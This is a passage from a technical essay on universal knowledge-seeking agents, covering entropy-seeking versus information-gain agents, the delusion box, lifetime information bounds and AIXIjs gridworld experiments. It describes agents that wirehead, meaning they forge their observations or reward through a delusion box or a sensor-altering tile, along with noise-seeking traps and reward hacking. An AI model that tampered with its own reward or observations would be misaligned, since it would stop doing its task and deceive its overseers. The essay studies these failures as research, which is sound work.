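Hibbard restates Ring and Orseau's claim more cautiously. He says the agent "may choose" observations from the environment over those from its own code, provided that the box programs cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability and that the agent cannot already predict the environment.

If the agent can predict the environment, it has no reason to prefer the world to the box. After step 8 of the cabinet example, only one combination is left, so every action is worth the same and the agent's choice depends on the tie-breaking rule. It may send A forever. It would learn nothing more by acting otherwise, but this means a designer can't rely on it to stay in touch with the world once it has no uncertainty left.

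The ban on random programs is more important. If the agent could write a program that tossed a fair coin, an agent with utility −ρ(h) would keep tossing it forever, because each toss would have two equally likely outcomes and so would seem informative. Orseau acknowledges in the MIRI interview that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments, because it may mistake noise for information.

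A deterministic program can also surprise an agent that has not worked out what the program will print. Suppose the agent tells the box to print the billionth binary digit of π. Ring and Orseau's agent has unlimited computing power and knows the digit before it appears. Every program consistent with its history also predicts that digit, so seeing it rules nothing out. A learner with limited computing power might not know the digit until the box printed it. In that case, Orseau's remark that the agent already knows what it would introduce would be false.

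### What Orseau proved about deterministic worlds

Orseau (2011) supplied a proof for the learning agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, published in the same year as Statement 4. He begins by objecting that AIXI depends on rewards, which a teacher has to provide. He places his own agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that weighs all possible programs but takes no actions. His agent needs no teacher because its only aim is to explore its world completely and optimally. He proves that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. He makes the same claim in the journal version, which has the same title (Orseau, 2014).

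Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, explain that this means the value of the agent's behaviour converges to the best possible value in every deterministic computable environment. Value here is measured by the agent's own standard of knowledge. "Strongly" means that the gap between the two values itself shrinks to zero. For a weakly optimal agent, only the average gap over its lifetime has to shrink to zero, so it may keep making occasional bad choices.

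AIXI explores too little to have such a guarantee, because exploring usually reduces its reward. The knowledge-seeking agent does not face this conflict. Orseau says in the MIRI interview that exploration is exploitation for such an agent, because exploring is its only goal.

The convergence result implies that the agent cannot let the delusion box block its view of the world forever while it could still learn from that world. Suppose the agent in the cabinet example sent A and B forever. Its weight would stay at 1/4, while the best behaviour could bring it down to 1/256 within six steps. If its target were at least six steps ahead, the agent would fall short of the best behaviour by about 0.246 at every step. The gap would never shrink, which the convergence result rules out. The agent may still revisit the box or use programs that do no harm.

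The result does not limit how long the agent can take to leave the box. An agent can waste any finite number of steps and still be optimal in the long run, and Leike thinks it unlikely that anyone can prove definite time limits for reward-seeking agents in such a large class of environments. Convergence also does not mean that the agent can predict what would have happened if it had acted differently. Leike and Hutter credit that ability to a later agent, which maximizes expected information gain.

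They also found that the version with utility −log₂ ρ(h) can go wrong without any randomness in what it observes. AIXI's prior gives weight to programs that stop before printing the next observation, so the agent's probabilities for that observation can add up to less than 1. Their example has two equally likely environments and two actions, α and β. If the agent chooses α, one environment prints 0 and the other prints 1, each with a weight of only 0.1. If it chooses β, both print 0 with a weight of 0.5. The agent can tell the environments apart only by choosing α. But it scores α at 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 20, or about 0.43, and β at 0.5 × log₂ 2, or 0.5, so it chooses β and learns nothing.

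Leike and Hutter fix this by rescaling the prior so that the probabilities of the next observation add up to 1. In the example, α is then worth one bit and β zero. They prove that with the rescaled prior and a finite horizon, a program can still converge on choices as close to optimal as the designer likes. The program gives no signal when it has converged, so a designer who stops it at any particular moment has no guarantee that its current answer is good.

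## When the box can emit noise: from seeking surprise to seeking information

A box program that tosses a fair coin would hold the interest of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent forever. Even if the agent understands the program completely, it has only an even chance of guessing the next digit, so it values the thousandth toss as much as the first.

In a deterministic world, the surprises run out because the surviving weight ρ(h) cannot fall below the prior of the true program. In a world with real chance, ρ(h) still measures how improbable the agent considered its history, but it no longer measures how much of the prior the agent has ruled out. Each toss of a fair coin halves ρ(h), so 100 tosses shrink it by a factor of about 10³⁰, even though the agent's beliefs about the world may be unchanged.

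This is why Hibbard's version of Statement 4 excludes box programs that generate all observations at random with equal probability. If there are N possible observations, the average surprise of one step cannot exceed log₂ N bits. Only a generator that makes every observation equally likely reaches that maximum, so nothing in the real world could be more attractive to the agent. Uneven noise is less attractive. Random digits with odds of 90 to 10 carry 0.47 bits of surprise on average, while an unopened drawer in the six-drawer cabinet carries 1 bit, so the agent would open all the drawers first, then go back to the noise and stay there.

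Banning random box programs would not stop the agent from seeking noise, because the world also contains noise. Orseau admits in the MIRI interview that the 2011 agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever", and adds that one could well consider this self-delusion. The television is part of the inner environment, so the agent could watch it all day even if the box passed everything through unchanged.

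### How surprise mixes doubt with chance

Later papers write ξ for the agent's own probability of an observation, where Ring and Orseau write ρ. Aslanides and colleagues distinguish two entropy-seeking agents. The Square-KSA has Ring and Orseau's utility, −ξ, and the Shannon-KSA has −log₂ ξ. (KSA stands for knowledge-seeking agent.) Their names come from the averages they maximize. For a single step with possible observations e, these are

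Square-KSA: −Σ ξ(e)²

Shannon-KSA: −Σ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e)

and the lower line is Shannon's formula for the entropy of the next observation. *AIXIjs* points out that the two utilities have nearly the same shape for observations with a probability above one half, but differ greatly for rare ones. To the Square-KSA, a one-in-a-million observation is barely better than a one-in-a-thousand observation. To the Shannon-KSA it is worth twice as much, 20 bits against 10.

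Both agents have the same flaw, which comes from the way they compute ξ(e):

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e)

The sum runs over all candidate worlds ν, where w(ν) is the weight the agent currently gives ν and ν(e) is the probability of e if ν is true. The weights represent the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in, and the probabilities ν(e) represent the noise within each world.

If every candidate is deterministic, ν(e) is always 0 or 1. The agent can then be unsure of its next observation only if it is unsure which candidate is true, so surprise reliably indicates that it has something to learn. This is no longer so when candidates can be noisy. Suppose ξ(e) is 1/2 for the digit 1. The agent may give equal weight to two deterministic candidates, one predicting 0 and the other 1, in which case the next digit will show which is wrong. Or it may be certain that the digit comes from a fair coin,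 in which case it will learn nothing from the digit. Since ξ(e) is the same in both cases, no utility that depends on ξ(e) alone can distinguish them.

An adversary could exploit this by giving a noise source more symbols. A source that prints one of 256 symbols at random gives the Shannon-KSA 8 bits at every step, eight times as much as a drawer. The agent would watch the source and never open the cabinet. Entropy-seeking agents got stuck in this way when Aslanides put a noisy tile in a simulated grid.

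### Counting only what changes the agent's beliefs

The repair is to reward the agent for changes in its beliefs instead of for surprise. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, define an information-seeking agent called the KL-KSA, which maximizes expected information gain. The information gain from an observation e is the fall in the entropy of the agent's weights:

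IG(e) = Ent(w) − Ent(w | e)

where Ent(w) is the entropy before the observation and Ent(w | e) the entropy after it. Tossing a coin that the agent knows to be fair leaves every weight unchanged, so the gain is zero.

The letters KL stand for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(e) log₂ [P(e) / Q(e)]

Suppose observations occur with probabilities P, and a forecaster believes Q. The divergence is the average number of extra bits by which the observations surprise this forecaster, compared with one who believes P. It is zero if P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the forecaster says 70%, the divergence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3), or about 0.168 bits. Swapping the 90% and 70% gives about 0.222 bits, so the divergence is not an ordinary distance, which would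 be the same in both directions.

The agent has to act before it sees e, so it needs the average gain over the observations it expects:

E[IG] = Σₑ ξ(e) · [Ent(w) − Ent(w | e)]

Bayes' rule gives the new weight of a candidate as w(ν | e) = w(ν) · ν(e) / ξ(e). Multiplying both sides by ξ(e) shows that ξ(e) · w(ν | e) equals w(ν) · ν(e). With this substitution, the average entropy after the observation becomes −Σ w(ν) Σₑ ν(e) log₂ w(ν | e). The entropy before the observation can take the same form, −Σ w(ν) Σₑ ν(e) log₂ w(ν), because each candidate's probabilities ν(e) add up to 1. Subtracting one from the other gives

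E[IG] = Σ w(ν) Σₑ ν(e) log₂ [w(ν | e) / w(ν)]

By Bayes' rule again, the ratio of the new weight to the old one is ν(e)/ξ(e), so

E[IG] = Σ w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ)

The expected information gain is therefore the average divergence between each candidate's forecast and the agent's blended forecast, with each candidate counted in proportion to its weight. If all the remaining candidates make the same forecast, the blend matches it and the expected gain is zero, whether that forecast is a certain 1 or a fair coin toss.

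Expanding the logarithms also shows exactly how the two kinds of agent differ:

Ent(ξ) = Σ w(ν) · Ent(ν) + Σ w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ)

The left side is the average surprise, which the Shannon-KSA maximizes. On the right, the first sum is the average noise within the candidate worlds, and the second is the expected information gain. The KL-KSA maximizes only the information gain. If every candidate world is deterministic, the noise is zero, so the two agents maximize the same quantity.

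Information gain also ranks the actions correctly in Leike and Hutter's example, where an entropy seeker preferred the uninformative action β to the informative action α. Without any rescaling of the prior, the belief-weighted divergence is zero for β and 0.1 bits for α, which is correct because α gives the agent a one-in-ten chance of learning one bit.

### A fair box and a doubtful coin

Suppose the agent can either send the box a program it knows will print fair random bits, or let the box pass everything through and toss a coin in the room. It believes the coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90% of the time, so its probability of heads is the average of 0.5 and 0.9, which is 0.7.

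| | Box printing fair bits | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 1, or of heads | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average utility for the Square-KSA | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| Average surprise, which the Shannon-KSA maximizes | 1 bit | 0.881 bits |
| Part of the surprise that is noise | 1 bit | 0.734 bits |
| Expected information gain, which the KL-KSA maximizes | 0 bits | 0.147 bits |

Both entropy-seeking agents choose the box, and the information seeker chooses the coin. The coin's gain of 0.147 bits is the average of the two candidates' divergences from the blended forecast, 0.168 for the biased candidate and 0.126 for the fair one. Information gain is defined as the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about the coin, which starts at one bit. If the agent sees heads, its probability that the coin is biased rises to 0.64 and its uncertainty falls by 0.06 bits. If it sees tails, that probability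 drops to 0.17 and its uncertainty falls by 0.35 bits. Heads has a probability of 0.7 and tails 0.3, so the expected fall is also 0.147 bits.

The coin becomes less interesting as the agent learns about it. After one toss, the expected gain from another is 0.141 bits if the coin landed heads and 0.076 if it landed tails. If the agent also had an untossed coin of the same kind and looked only one step ahead, it would now switch to that coin. This fits what Orseau told MIRI while he and his colleagues were finishing the 2013 paper. He expected the new agent not to dwell too long on one source of information, and to explore elsewhere before coming back to it.

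If the first coin is fair, the agent needs roughly nine tosses on average to become 99% sure of it. Further tosses then have almost no value for the information seeker, but for the Shannon-KSA each is still worth nearly one bit, about as much as the box.

The same calculation applies to an agent that does not know whether the box's random generator is fair. The agent has a reason to watch the random digits for a while, because they are evidence about the generator. It loses interest once it knows how the generator behaves, although it still cannot predict a single digit.

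An observation can also make the agent less certain. Suppose it is 90% sure that the coin is biased, and then sees tails. Its probability that the coin is biased falls to 0.64 and its uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 0.94, so the information gain is negative. It seems odd to penalize an agent for discovering that it was overconfident. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) instead defines the gain from an observation as the divergence of the new weights from the old ones. By that measure, seeing tails gains the agent 0.34 bits. The two measures have the same average over everything the agent might see, 0.062 bits in this case, so they lead to the same choices.

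### Why a box the agent understands cannot add information

A designer would like to know that the agent prefers the real world to any box program it understands, whether or not the program is random. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) makes this easy to prove by writing the KL-KSA's value as the mutual information between the environment and the agent's future observations, given its planned actions. The mutual information I(X : Y) is how much learning Y is expected to reduce uncertainty about X. When X is the unknown environment and Y is the observations, this is the expected information gain.

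A standard theorem about mutual information, the data-processing inequality, covers the delusion box. Suppose someone computes Z from Y, perhaps adding some randomness that has nothing to do with X. Then

I(X : Z) ≤ I(X : Y)

so processing can destroy information about X but cannot create any. To see why, consider how much Y and Z together reveal about X. Anyone who knows Y learns nothing more about X from Z, so together they reveal I(X : Y). Counting in the other order, they reveal I(X : Z) plus whatever Y adds to it. What Y adds cannot be negative, so I(X : Z) cannot be larger than I(X : Y).

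For the delusion box, X is the inner environment, Y is its output and Z is what the agent observes after the box program has run. Take a drawer that is equally likely to hold a ball or be empty:

| Box program | Average surprise | Information about the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the digit through | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Always swap 0 and 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Swap 0 and 1 with probability 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |
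| Replace the digit with a fair coin toss | 1 bit | 0 bits |

An entropy seeker is indifferent between these four programs because it is equally likely to see 0 or 1 under each. An information seeker rejects the two that add randomness and is indifferent between the other two.

The result still holds when a plan lasts more than one step, as most do, and what the agent sees early on affects what it does later. This is because an agent that lets everything through can do the processing itself. Suppose one agent scrambles its observations and uses the scrambled digits to decide which drawer to open next. Another agent could look at the real digits, scramble them in the same way in its own memory, and open the same drawers. It would have both the scrambled digits and the real ones, so it would know at least as much as the first agent at every step.

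This reasoning depends on Ring and Orseau's assumption that the inner environment does not react to the agent's choice of box program. If a lamp in the room lit up whenever the agent blinded itself, blinding itself briefly could be a useful experiment. The agent must also know how the box works, since otherwise its observations carry information about the box as well as the world. Once the agent has nothing left to learn about the inner environment, all box programs tie at zero because none can give it more information.

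The inequality tightens the last step of Ring and Orseau's Statement 4 and extends their conclusion to random programs, but it requires replacing their utility function.

### A limit on how much there is to learn

The data-processing inequality applies to a box the agent already understands. It does not limit how long the agent may spend finding out how the box works. To bound that time, one can add up the information the agent gains over its whole life.

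The gain at each step is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. These gains add up to the entropy of the prior minus the entropy at the end, because the entropies in between cancel. Entropy cannot be negative, so the total gain is at most the entropy of the prior. Cohen and colleagues give a version of this proof.

In the cabinet example, the box and the drawers have 256 equally likely combinations, so the prior has an entropy of 8 bits. The agent gains one bit at each of its eight steps and has then learned everything. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased, the agent can learn at most 1 bit from it, however often it tosses the coin. A Shannon-KSA, by contrast, counts 1 bit from a fair random generator at every step, so its total grows without limit.

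The bound also limits the number of worthwhile steps. An agent whose prior has an entropy of 8 bits can expect at most 80 steps at which it stands to gain 0.1 bits or more. But that expectation is based on the agent's own prior, and the real world may be one it considered unlikely. To get a guarantee for the real world, Cohen and colleagues divide the bound by that world's prior weight. If the weight is 1/256, the limit rises from 8 bits to 2,048. The agent's interest must still end eventually, but the limit gives a designer little idea of when.

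A much tighter limit applies to the agent's prediction errors. If w is the prior weight the agent gives to the true world, then the probability ξ it gives to any history is at least w times that history's probability in the true world. So, on average, the agent's total surprise over a lifetime can exceed that of someone who knows the true world by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a weight of 1/256, this is 8 bits. If a 1,000-bit program generated an endless film, and the agent gave that program a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the film could surprise it by at most 1,000 bits in total. The agent might keep learning from the film indefinitely, but the amount it learned per frame would have to shrink towards zero.

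Agents that seek something other than information can use the lifetime bound to control their exploration. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq, normally seeks reward but sometimes takes a step in an exploratory plan instead. It does so with probability at most a constant times the information it expects from the plan. They explain that with a prior of finite entropy "there is only a finite amount of information to gain", so the probability of exploring falls to zero. They also prove that Inq's reward converges to the best possible in every computable environment, including noisy ones, provided the agent does not become ever more far-sighted.

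If the environment contains a delusion box, the best possible reward is a forged 1 at every step. That guarantee requires Inq's reward to converge to the best possible, so Inq must eventually forge its reward if ordinary work earns less. AIXI might miss the box because it explores too little, but adding curiosity to a reward-seeking agent removes that accidental protection. The information seeker's indifference to the box therefore does not carry over to agents that use information only to find reward.

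*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) applies the bound to an agent that explores by handing control to a human mentor. The probability p of handing over an episode is at most a constant times the information the agent would expect from the mentor's actions. Since the agent receives that information only if it hands over, its expected gain from the episode is at least a constant times p². The total gain is finite, so the sum of p² over all episodes is finite too, and handovers become rare. They need not stop, though. If the probabilities were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their squares would have a finite sum, but the probabilities themselves would add up to infinity, and the agent would still call on its mentor infinitely often.

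### Priors with infinite entropy

The lifetime bound is useful only if the prior has finite entropy, and AIXI's prior does not. That prior gives a world the weight 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length in bits of the world's shortest program. Each world adds n times its weight to the entropy. As a simplified example, suppose the worlds whose shortest program has n bits have a total weight proportional to 1/n². These totals have a finite sum, as a prior requires. But the same worlds add an amount proportional to n × 1/n² = 1/n to the entropy, and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

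Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the weight to 2⁻ⁿ⁽¹⁺ᵋ⁾, where ε is any positive number, and rescaling so that the weights add up to 1. If ε is 0.1, a 100-bit world's weight before rescaling is 2⁻¹¹⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The agent still considers every computable world but gives somewhat less weight to complicated ones.

A designer who keeps AIXI's prior cannot define information gain as a fall in entropy, because the difference between two infinite entropies is undefined. The formula Σ w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ) still works over any fixed number of steps. If there are N possible observations, m steps can yield at most m · log₂ N bits, so the agent can compare its plans. Leike says the values may not converge with an infinite horizon. Two plans could then both be worth infinitely many bits. As remedies, he mentions discounting future gains or choosing a prior with finite entropy.

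Even if the prior has infinite entropy, the agent remains uninterested in a box it understands. If all the candidates predict the same output from a box program, or the same probabilities for each symbol, the expected gain is zero under any prior. The limit on excess surprise, log₂(1/w) bits, also remains finite for each individual world. Only the average of this limit over all worlds is infinite, because the prior includes increasingly complicated worlds that are less and less likely but would give the agent more and more to learn.

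### What the 2013 agent learns

Orseau and colleagues designed the KL-KSA for any set of candidate worlds that one can put in a numbered list, with any prior over them. They concentrate on the set of all computable worlds, including noisy ones, with a prior based on Solomonoff's. They prove that the agent does not count noise as information, and that it comes to know its true environment well enough to predict what would follow even from actions it never chooses. (They also show that it avoids inescapable traps.)

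AIXI is not guaranteed to learn to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. It learns to predict what follows from its own behaviour, but if it wrongly believes that an untried drawer contains nothing of value, it may never open the drawer and find out. If an information seeker's candidate hypotheses make different predictions about the drawer, that alone gives it a reason to open it.

The proof for Inq applies this reasoning when the prior has finite entropy. Suppose the real results of some plan of a fixed length would keep differing from the agent's forecast. The information expected from that plan is at least the current weight of the true world multiplied by the divergence between the true world's forecast and the agent's. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the weight of the true world never approaches zero. The plan's expected gain would therefore not shrink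 to zero either, and Inq would keep having a real chance of carrying it out. But then the gains over Inq's lifetime would add up to infinity, which contradicts the bound. So the difference must shrink towards zero for every plan of that length, including plans the agent never follows.

An agent that replanned at every step could keep postponing learning, like the knowledge seeker whose target always stayed twenty steps ahead. Inq avoids this by sometimes continuing a plan that it could have begun several steps earlier, so every plan has some chance of being completed.

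By learning about actions it doesn't take, an agent with a delusion box eventually knows what it would see if it let the world through, even while it is sending the box a different program. It can still return to the box, but when it does, it has no mistaken belief about what lies behind the box that further exploration could correct.

Sources differ on which environments another theorem covers. The theorem concerns strong asymptotic optimality when value is measured by expected information gain. Leike and Hutter state it for deterministic computable environments, where Orseau had already proved the corresponding result for the 2011 agent. *AIXIjs* states it for general environments, including noisy ones.

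Even an agent that predicts perfectly may never become certain which world it is in. *AIXIjs* gives the example of a theory that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. The agent can refute that theory by waiting until Wednesday, but other theories put the change a year or a century later, and no finite history refutes them all. Nor can the agent refute every theory in which a random generator in the box eventually starts printing a message, say after its millionth digit, so it never quite loses interest in the generator.

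## What happened when these agents were run in small simulated worlds

The results so far concern agents that consider every computable world and plan without error. Nobody can build such an agent, but a programmer can apply the same decision rule in a world small enough that the agent has only a few possibilities to consider. Aslanides and colleagues did this with *AIXIjs*, which runs in a web browser. They published the first experiments comparing the Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA, which seek surprise, with the KL-KSA, which seeks information gain.

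### A maze with one hidden dispenser

The world is a maze on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. The agent starts in the top left corner, and at each step it moves one tile or stays still. It then observes which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls and receives a reward. One tile holds a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends there. The dispenser looks like an empty tile, so the agent can identify it only by receiving this reward. The knowledge-seeking agents do not value the reward, but they observe it, so it can surprise or inform them.

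Each agent ran 50 times in the same maze, for 200 steps a run, and planned six steps ahead. With five actions available at each step, there are 15,625 possible sequences of six actions, and each sequence can lead to different observations. The program could not check them all, so it used Monte Carlo tree search, which sampled 600 imagined futures per move and focused on the plans that looked best. An agent's score was the share of reachable tiles it visited.

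The agents also needed a prior. Listing every possible maze is impractical, since even a 6-by-6 grid with two kinds of tile has 2³⁶ layouts, or about 70 billion. The experiments used two simpler sets of beliefs:

- With location-only beliefs, the agent knows the walls and the payout odds, and is unsure only where the dispenser is. That leaves at most 100 candidates, one for each tile.
- With tile-by-tile beliefs, the agent has a separate opinion about each tile, including whether it is a wall and how often it pays. It does not assume that there is only one dispenser.

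### Noise beside the starting point

In one experiment, *AIXIjs* placed a tile that produced random observations next to the start of a maze. The set of possible observations was so large that the agent assigned each one a lower probability than anything it expected to see elsewhere. The Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA watched the noise and stopped exploring. The KL-KSA ignored the tile and explored the maze as usual. Later tests of neural-network agents, such as those in *CIG* (2026), use similar distractions.

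The noise tile gives the agent the same choice as a delusion box programmed to print random bits, between endless surprise and a world it can learn about. The tile is not a delusion box, however, because the agent cannot program it. It is a worst case, designed to trap entropy seekers. The ordinary maze contains a milder source of noise, the dispenser.

### How much of the maze each agent explored

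Without the noise tile, the agents had visited these shares of the maze after 200 steps:

| Agent | Tile-by-tile beliefs | Location-only beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 98.8 ± 0.93% | 77.2 ± 20.6% |
| Square-KSA | 86.9 ± 7.8% | 66.2 ± 27.4% |
| Shannon-KSA | 72.7 ± 10.0% | 65.9 ± 29.6% |

The number after each ± is one standard deviation, which measures how much single runs differed. Each average covers 50 runs, so its standard error is about seven times smaller. With tile-by-tile beliefs, the KL-KSA leads the Square-KSA by 12 points, which is more than ten times the standard error of the difference, so chance cannot explain it. With location-only beliefs, it leads by 11 points, which is only a little over twice the standard error and so much weaker evidence.

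With a separate belief about each tile, the KL-KSA had seen more than 90% of the maze by step 100. In one run it first reached the dispenser at step 72 and then moved on, because it still knew little about other tiles. It had visited every reachable tile long before step 200, but at that point it still had a little to learn because it never completely rules out a reward. After v visits to a tile without a reward, it estimates a 1/(v + 2) chance of one on the next visit. For an estimate of this kind, the expected information gain from a tile that has never given a reward is 0.28 bits on the first visit, 0.20 on the second and 0.06 on the ninth. New tiles are therefore worth more to the agent than old ones, though the value of an old tile never falls to zero.

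The dispenser distracts the entropy seekers because each step there gives them 0.81 bits of surprise on average, even once they know that it gives a reward three times out of four. With location-only beliefs, the rest of the maze is by then completely predictable, so they stay on the dispenser for the rest of the run. With tile-by-tile beliefs, an unvisited tile has an even chance of giving a reward, which makes it worth a full bit of surprise. That may be why they explored more in that version.

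### An agent with nothing left to learn

The KL-KSA also has no reason to keep exploring after its first reward if its beliefs cover only the dispenser's location. No other tile gives reward, so the agent then knows where the dispenser is. It assigns all its probability to that location, which brings the entropy to zero, and no action can reduce it further. *AIXIjs* breaks ties between actions at random, so the agent wanders.

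This explains why the KL-KSA's scores varied so much. In some runs it found the dispenser early and spent the remaining steps moving around tiles it had already seen, while in others it searched most of the maze first. This also explains at least part of its lead over the entropy seekers, which stayed on the dispenser while the KL-KSA occasionally wandered onto a new tile.

An agent in this version can learn everything its model leaves uncertain and still score low, because the score counts tiles. The agent started with at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, of uncertainty about the dispenser's location, and the first payout removed whatever was left. Visiting more tiles after that gave it no new information. With the same utility function in the same maze, one agent explored almost everything and another had nothing left to learn partway through, because the models the designer gave them could represent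 different uncertainties.

This weakens the case for a knowledge-seeking agent that someone could build. Ring and Orseau's agent considers every program, so a rich inner environment will occupy it for a very long time. An agent with a short list of candidate programs can settle on one before it has seen most of the world. From then on, it assigns zero value to both a delusion box and the real world.

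A designer can postpone this by giving the agent more candidates, but the KL-KSA's running time grows with the square of their number, because it has to compute the entropy of its beliefs at every step of every imagined future. Tile-by-tile beliefs avoid a long list of candidates by treating the tiles as unrelated, but the agent then cannot use one tile to learn about another. For example, finding a dispenser gives it no reason to doubt that there are more.

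Counting tiles also makes it hard to distinguish a search for information from a preference for new places. Cohen and colleagues later used *AIXIjs* to compare Inq, their reward seeker that sometimes follows exploratory plans, with BayesExp, which explores when it expects to gain enough information, and with Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampling agent picks one candidate world at random, according to its weight, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. The three earned similar rewards on a 10-by-10 grid. On a 20-by-20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did about equally well and beat Thompson sampling, which tended to act at random whenever the dispenser in its chosen world was too far away to plan for. But as Cohen and colleagues say, exploring well in a grid world just means visiting new states. The noise tile is a better test of information seeking, and they did not report using one.

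### Errors that come from planning

The gap between the Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA with tile-by-tile beliefs surprised Aslanides, because theory gave little reason to expect it. *AIXIjs* attributes it to the planner. The planner chooses which imagined futures to sample next by weighing how valuable a plan looks against how rarely it has tried that plan. It must first put values on a common scale, which requires the smallest and largest possible utilities. The Square-KSA's utility always lies between −1 and 0, but the Shannon-KSA's has no upper limit, because an observation can be arbitrarily improbable, so the programmer has to guess one.

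If the guessed scale is too low, the agent may keep returning to an empty tile for an increasingly unlikely reward. After 98 fruitless visits, a reward would carry 6.6 bits of surprise, but its probability is only 1/100, so it adds just 0.07 bits to the average. A planner that samples a few hundred futures on the wrong scale can easily overrate that contribution. If the guess is too high, all plans look almost equally good and the planner divides its samples among too many of them. The Shannon-KSA's 72.7% is therefore poor evidence about how an ideal Shannon-KSA would explore.

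When the agents have location-only beliefs, the dispenser is the maze's only lasting source of noise and its only source of reward, so an entropy seeker that settles there collects reward without seeking it. Aslanides compared the entropy seekers with a reward-seeking agent that had the same prior, discounting and planner. Both entropy seekers earned more reward than that agent, and this result also remains unexplained.

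In theory, an agent that plans perfectly for reward should expect at least as much reward as any other agent with the same beliefs. *AIXIjs* considers two explanations for the anomaly and finds neither plausible. One is that the planner finds noise more easily than reward, but raising the reward seeker's samples from 600 to 2,000 per move gave a similar result. The other is a bug that affects only reward seekers, but their code differs from the other agents' by only one line. The theoretical guarantee requires exact planning, which neither kind of agent did, so the anomaly probably comes from the approximation or the code. It is still a reason for caution about small differences between these agents.

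In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) calculate the best behaviour exactly instead of using the planner. The agent faces a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between inspecting the machine and keeping a display running. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off the display, which shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm either way.

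Agents rewarded at each step by the Shannon or Square formula provably always choose the display if they discount the future at a constant rate, however slightly. An agent rewarded for information gain inspects the machine. This proof supports the result of the noise-tile experiment without depending on sampling.

The proof also shows that the information seeker must discount later information to prefer the inspection. Its prior gives the alarm an even chance of never ringing, and the probability that it rings at a given step halves with each later step, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty in total. An agent that skips the inspection still gains 2 bits in the long run, because a long silence gradually convinces it that the alarm will never ring. Without discounting, the two choices yield the same information over an infinite lifetime, but after any finite silence the agent that skipped the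 inspection cannot rule out a later ring.

### The wireheading tile

A separate demonstration in *AIXIjs* comes closer to a delusion box. Its grid contains the blue sensor-altering tile mentioned earlier, which sets every later reward the agent sees to the software's maximum. A reward-seeking agent searches for the dispenser until the blue tile comes within its six-step planning range, then heads straight for the tile. Afterwards every action yields the same reward, and the agent does nothing useful. Ring and Orseau predicted this behaviour for a reward seeker confident that it has found a box.

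No one appears to have published a run of a knowledge-seeking agent with this tile. The thesis shows the tile only with the reward seeker. The test would be easy to set up, because *AIXIjs* is open-source and includes all three knowledge-seeking agents.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, knew of no experiment on wireheading theory before this demonstration. They added three tiles to the software. The first changes the reward function so that every state earns the maximum. The second replaces every later observation with a view of gold all around, and the third alters the sensor so that every tile appears to contain gold. The last two are much closer to Ring and Orseau's box because they falsify what the agent sees, not only its reward. All the agents tested sought reward. On grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20, those that planned far enough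 ahead consistently used the tiles, while weaker planners sometimes missed them.

The theory suggests that a KL-KSA with location-only beliefs should avoid the original blue tile while it is still searching for the dispenser, because payouts are its only evidence of where the dispenser is and the tile would hide them permanently. Once it has found the dispenser, it has no more information to lose by stepping on the tile, and its random walk could take it there by accident. With tile-by-tile beliefs, it should keep away for longer, because it can always learn a little more from payouts. These predictions assume that the agent knows what the tile does. If it did not, it might step on the tile to find out and, unlike with Ring and Orseau's box, be unable to undo the effect.

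More recent wireheading experiments have not filled the gap. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents that were rewarded for relieving internal needs, with a provable cap on their total reward. The agents learned with PPO, a standard training algorithm. In both tasks, they relieved their needs but left the task unsolved, although solving it would have yielded more reward at every setting the experimenters checked. Adding a modest penalty for resetting the signal restored task performance.

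Information gain also has a lifetime cap if the prior has finite entropy, but these results suggest that a cap alone would not stop an agent from forging its observations. A KL-KSA is protected because observations it knows it has forged carry no information. That argument is about the best plan, which the PPO agents did not find.

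## Learning progress as a reward for agents that can be built

An agent can compute expected information gain in a maze with 100 candidate worlds. That is not feasible for a robot that learns from camera images. Its model of the world is usually a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network makes predictions, but it does not keep a list of candidate worlds with a probability for each. Designers therefore base the reward on how well the network predicts, which they can measure.

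### Being wrong and becoming less wrong

Let L(θ, x) be the loss of a model with weights θ on data x, meaning a measure of how badly it predicts x. One common loss is the model's surprise in bits, −log₂ of the probability it gave to x. A designer can turn this into a reward in two ways:

prediction error = L(θ_old, x)

learning progress = L(θ_old, x) − L(θ_new, x)

Here θ_old and θ_new are the model's weights before and after it trains on its latest data. The first formula rewards the agent for wrong predictions, while the second rewards it when training improves its predictions.

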